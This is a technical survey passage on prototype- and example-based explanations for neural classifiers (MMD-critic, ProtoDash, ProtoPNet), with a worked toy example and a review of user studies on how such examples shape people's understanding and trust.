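Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. Jitkrittum (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a talk on the paper, gives the score that a set S of m prototypes should maximise:

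J(S) = (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_{j in S} k(x_i, x_j) − (1/m²) Σ_{i, j in S} k(x_i, x_j)

Here k is a kernel, and i in the first sum runs over all n examples. The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to many examples, and the second penalises prototypes that are similar to each other. Maximising the score brings the distribution of the prototypes as close as possible to that of the data.

The criticisms are the examples where the two distributions differ most. For an example x, the difference is

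f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i k(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ_{j in S} k(x, x_j)

MMD-critic selects as criticisms examples with large positive or negative values of f(x), with an extra term that favours variety. Among photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

An example can be unusual in the data without being difficult for the model. Suppose the kernel for the six blue points is e raised to minus half the squared distance. The greedy search then picks C and F, in that order, as prototypes. The main criticism is E, with a difference of 0.18, while A's difference is only 0.05 because C is nearby. Yet the network gives E a 95% probability of being blue and misclassifies A.

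The result also depends on the search method. Trying every pair would select B and D, which score 0.23 instead of the greedy search's 0.20, and the main criticism would then be A. Under certain conditions, the greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. But for six examples, the conditions Jitkrittum lists require the similarity between any two different examples to be at most 1/273 of an example's similarity to itself. C and D, with a similarity of 0.60, don't meet this requirement. It gets stricter roughly with the cube of the number of examples, so it would exclude most useful kernels on a real dataset.

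### Prototypes with weights

MMD-critic counts all its prototypes equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight w_j of zero or more and maximise

Σ_j w_j μ_j − ½ Σ_{i, j} w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j)

where μ_j is the average similarity of candidate j to the data it should represent. At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate whose weight would raise this total fastest, then recalculates all the weights. The criticisms are the examples farthest from the prototypes or those with the smallest weights. These weights describe the data and have nothing to do with representer weights.

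ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. When the target images all showed the same digit, it picked almost only images of that digit from a mixed set of 1,500. Two older methods picked the same mixture whatever the target. In a test with a retailer, ProtoDash selected regular customers who resembled members of the loyalty programme. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year. This is good evidence that prototypes can capture a useful pattern, though there was no classifier's decision to explain.

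### Prototypes inside the network

The methods so far choose prototypes without consulting the classifier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, instead built a network, ProtoPNet, that makes its decisions by comparing parts of an image with prototypes. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one per patch. For each prototype, the network finds the nearest patch and converts the distance d into a similarity:

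similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + τ))

The small constant τ keeps the similarity finite. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.95 to a prototype showing the head of that species and 1.45 to a prototype showing the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Training adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The cluster term is the average squared distance from each training image's best-matching patch to the nearest prototype of its own class. The separation term is minus the same average for prototypes of other classes, so it falls as patches move away from those prototypes. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that people can see what it represents. Finally, they refit the last layer.

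ProtoPNet's prototypes directly affect its decisions, but the photographs they come from aren't necessarily influential in the earlier sense. If one of these photographs were deleted and the network retrained, another might supply a nearly identical patch. The explanations can also show only training images that supplied a prototype, and there are just ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species. Two photographs of the same species can still match different prototypes most strongly.

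Prototypes can also be uninformative or redundant. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows a set of ProtoPNet prototypes in which five depict background and others repeat the same wing pattern. The paper's own network, trained to focus on the bird, classified 200 species with 81.7% accuracy and scored 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity. An older network, PixPNet, had more diverse prototypes (0.450) but much lower coverage (0.250). ProtoPShare, also older, nearly matched the new network's coverage but was only 74.4% accurate.

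*OPAL* (2026) uses labelled body parts to check whether prototypes have a consistent meaning and remain stable. ProtoPNet scored 28.3 for consistency and 56.7 for stability. Removing two components from OPAL's network barely lowered its accuracy but made both scores much worse. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's prototypes make sense as explanations.

*ProDG* (2026) generates prototype images for an existing network without access to its training data. In a user study, participants compared an explanation based on the classes that an image activated most strongly with one based on random classes. On ImageNet, they picked the first as the better match significantly more often than chance. Random classes are a weak baseline, though, and generated images don't show which training examples support a decision.

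### Typical examples and influential ones

Bien and Tibshirani's method keeps seven prototypes for the digit 1, and these would be the same no matter how well the classifier performed. Computing distances from a network's feature vectors would make the prototypes depend on that network, but the ones the network classifies confidently would still have small representer weights.

Typical examples have small individual weights, but the retraining tests by Li and colleagues suggest that they matter as a group. A network trained without any ordinary 4s would struggle to recognise the digit. A prototype can reasonably represent such a group, as long as nobody presents it as the one example that caused the decision.

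Examples at the global end of a support spectrum are more like criticisms than prototypes, since they and criticisms both tend to be exceptions. As E and A show, they differ in that a criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent badly, while a globally important example has a low score for its own class.

Condensation methods are even more closely related. They shrink a training set while trying to preserve a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy, and Bien and Tibshirani note that they tend to keep examples on the boundary between classes. Bien and Tibshirani's own method instead selects sevens with and without a serif but avoids any seven that looks too much like a 1. Agussurja and colleagues value such borderline examples because points near a boundary are important for telling the two classes apart. These points help to fix where the boundary lies, but they are poor illustrations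 of what a seven looks like.

### A list from typical to specific

Replacing the negated class score with closeness to the class's average feature vector, which is (1.13, 0.85) for the six blue points, would make the support spectrum start with a typical example. The support set and the local measure would stay the same. This variant is an illustration, not a published method.

| Point | Distance from class mean | Local importance for the input (2, 1) | In the general support set? |
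|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.49 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 1.36 | 0.7 | Yes |
| C | 0.37 | 2.5 | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | 4.6 | Yes |
| E | 1.49 | 3.2 | Yes |
| F | 1.90 | 7.2 | No |

The list is now C, D. The outlier A drops out because C is both closer to the mean and more similar to the input. B drops out for the same reason, and D is chosen over E. The lists for two other inputs also change.

| Input | Original general list | List from typical to specific |
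|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A, B, C, D | C, D |
| (1.2, 1.8) | A, B, C, D, E | C, D, E |
| (5, 2) | A, C, D, F | C, D, F |

All three lists still start with the same example, but it is now an ordinary blue point that the network classifies correctly. Someone who has never seen the class learns what it looks like before reaching the examples specific to the input.

The reader no longer learns that the training data contain a blue point that the network classifies as red. That could matter a great deal to someone looking for wrong labels, or for a rule like the one Nematov and colleagues planted in French text messages. The new starting point also had less effect on the model, since C's representer weight is less than half of A's. The list still ends with specific examples, but it doesn't run from globally important to locally important.

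Agussurja and colleagues reason that a short list indicates a lack of support, but with prototype-based selection it also can indicate that the input is typical. For example, an input at (1.1, 0.8) is almost exactly at the class mean, and C is both the most typical member of its support set and the most similar to the input. The list therefore contains only C, whereas the original method gives A, B and C.

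The support set only decides where the general list stops in the original method, but in this variant it can remove the examples the list should start with. The input at (0.8, 0.4) has a blue score of 1.2, and only A and B score lower, so its list consists of B alone. C is excluded even though it is the most typical blue point and the nearest to this input. This kind of list would probably work better without a support set.

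The class mean also has weaknesses. Adding the earlier outlier G at (10, −8) would move the mean to (2.4, −0.41) and make D the most typical point. Choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the others would avoid this, since that point is C with or without G. A class with two distinct styles is harder to handle, because its mean may lie between them, where there are no examples. Counting how many members of the class lie within a fixed radius of each point, as in Bien and Tibshirani's method, would work better for such classes. With a radius of 1.35, it also gives the list C, D for the input at (2, 1).

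ProtoDash offers another way to build such a list, because it accepts any target data. Its first choice is a typical example if the target is the whole class, and the nearest neighbour if the target is the input alone. One could shift the weight gradually from the class to the input and record each new first choice. With the kernel used above, the first choice for the input at (2, 1) changes from C to D when the input has about 15% of the weight. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real classifier.

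### What people make of different kinds of examples

Kim and colleagues tested with four participants whether criticisms help. In each question, participants saw a photograph of an animal and chose which of six groups it belonged to, such as red fox or kit fox. They saw each group represented in one of four ways.

| What represented each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
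| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Both selections with prototypes did much better than random examples, but four participants are far too few to support a firm conclusion, a problem Jitkrittum also raised. The advantage of adding criticisms is especially doubtful, since the standard deviations were 20 and 41 percentage points and the answers took longer. The task tested how well people learned the groups, not whether they understood a classifier.

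Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) used a far larger sample and a real classifier in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*. They tested explanations on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative explanations showed training drawings of the object the person had meant to draw. Microsoft's *Image recognition* describes the ones for an avocado as examples of drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. Comparative explanations showed similar drawings of other objects.

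When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw the normative explanation felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinions, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. These results favour typical examples only if the aim is to make people feel informed. Because the network had just made a mistake, people may have been wrong to rate it as more capable, and an explanation that revealed a limitation may have been more useful.

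Other studies also suggest that explanations can make wrong predictions more convincing. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 participants judged a digit classifier's answers. Seeing similar training examples made people regard its errors as more correct. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in a wrong prediction the more explanation the model gave. A typical example of the predicted class is easy to find even when the prediction is wrong, so showing one could well have the same effect. A list that starts with such an example should probably also include a typical example of the closest rival class.

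The evidence that contrast helps is mixed, however. All 33 volunteers in the AIDE study said that it did, but they had no other method to compare it with. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) had participants recruited online estimate a numerical value, and compared no explanation, feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual, which show how an input would have to change to get a different result. The study did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for single counterfactual examples. These counterfactuals are invented cases rather than training examples, and the task wasn't classification, so the result is only a reason not to assume that contrast always helps.

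People may not want the smallest possible contrast either. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues in which participants explained misclassified images by editing them. Participants often made larger changes than necessary, which brought the images closer to a prototype of the class. The paper also cautions that prototype methods often assume familiarity with the subject that non-experts lack. For example, someone who can't tell two sparrow species apart may learn little from a patch of a typical sparrow's head.

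Distance from the input also matters. *Comparables XAI* (2026) found that people were willing to consider a hypothetical example close to the input over a real one farther away, but trusted the hypothetical one somewhat less. Training examples have the advantage of being real, but a typical member of the class may be so far from an unusual input that the reader sees little connection until the list reaches its more specific entries.
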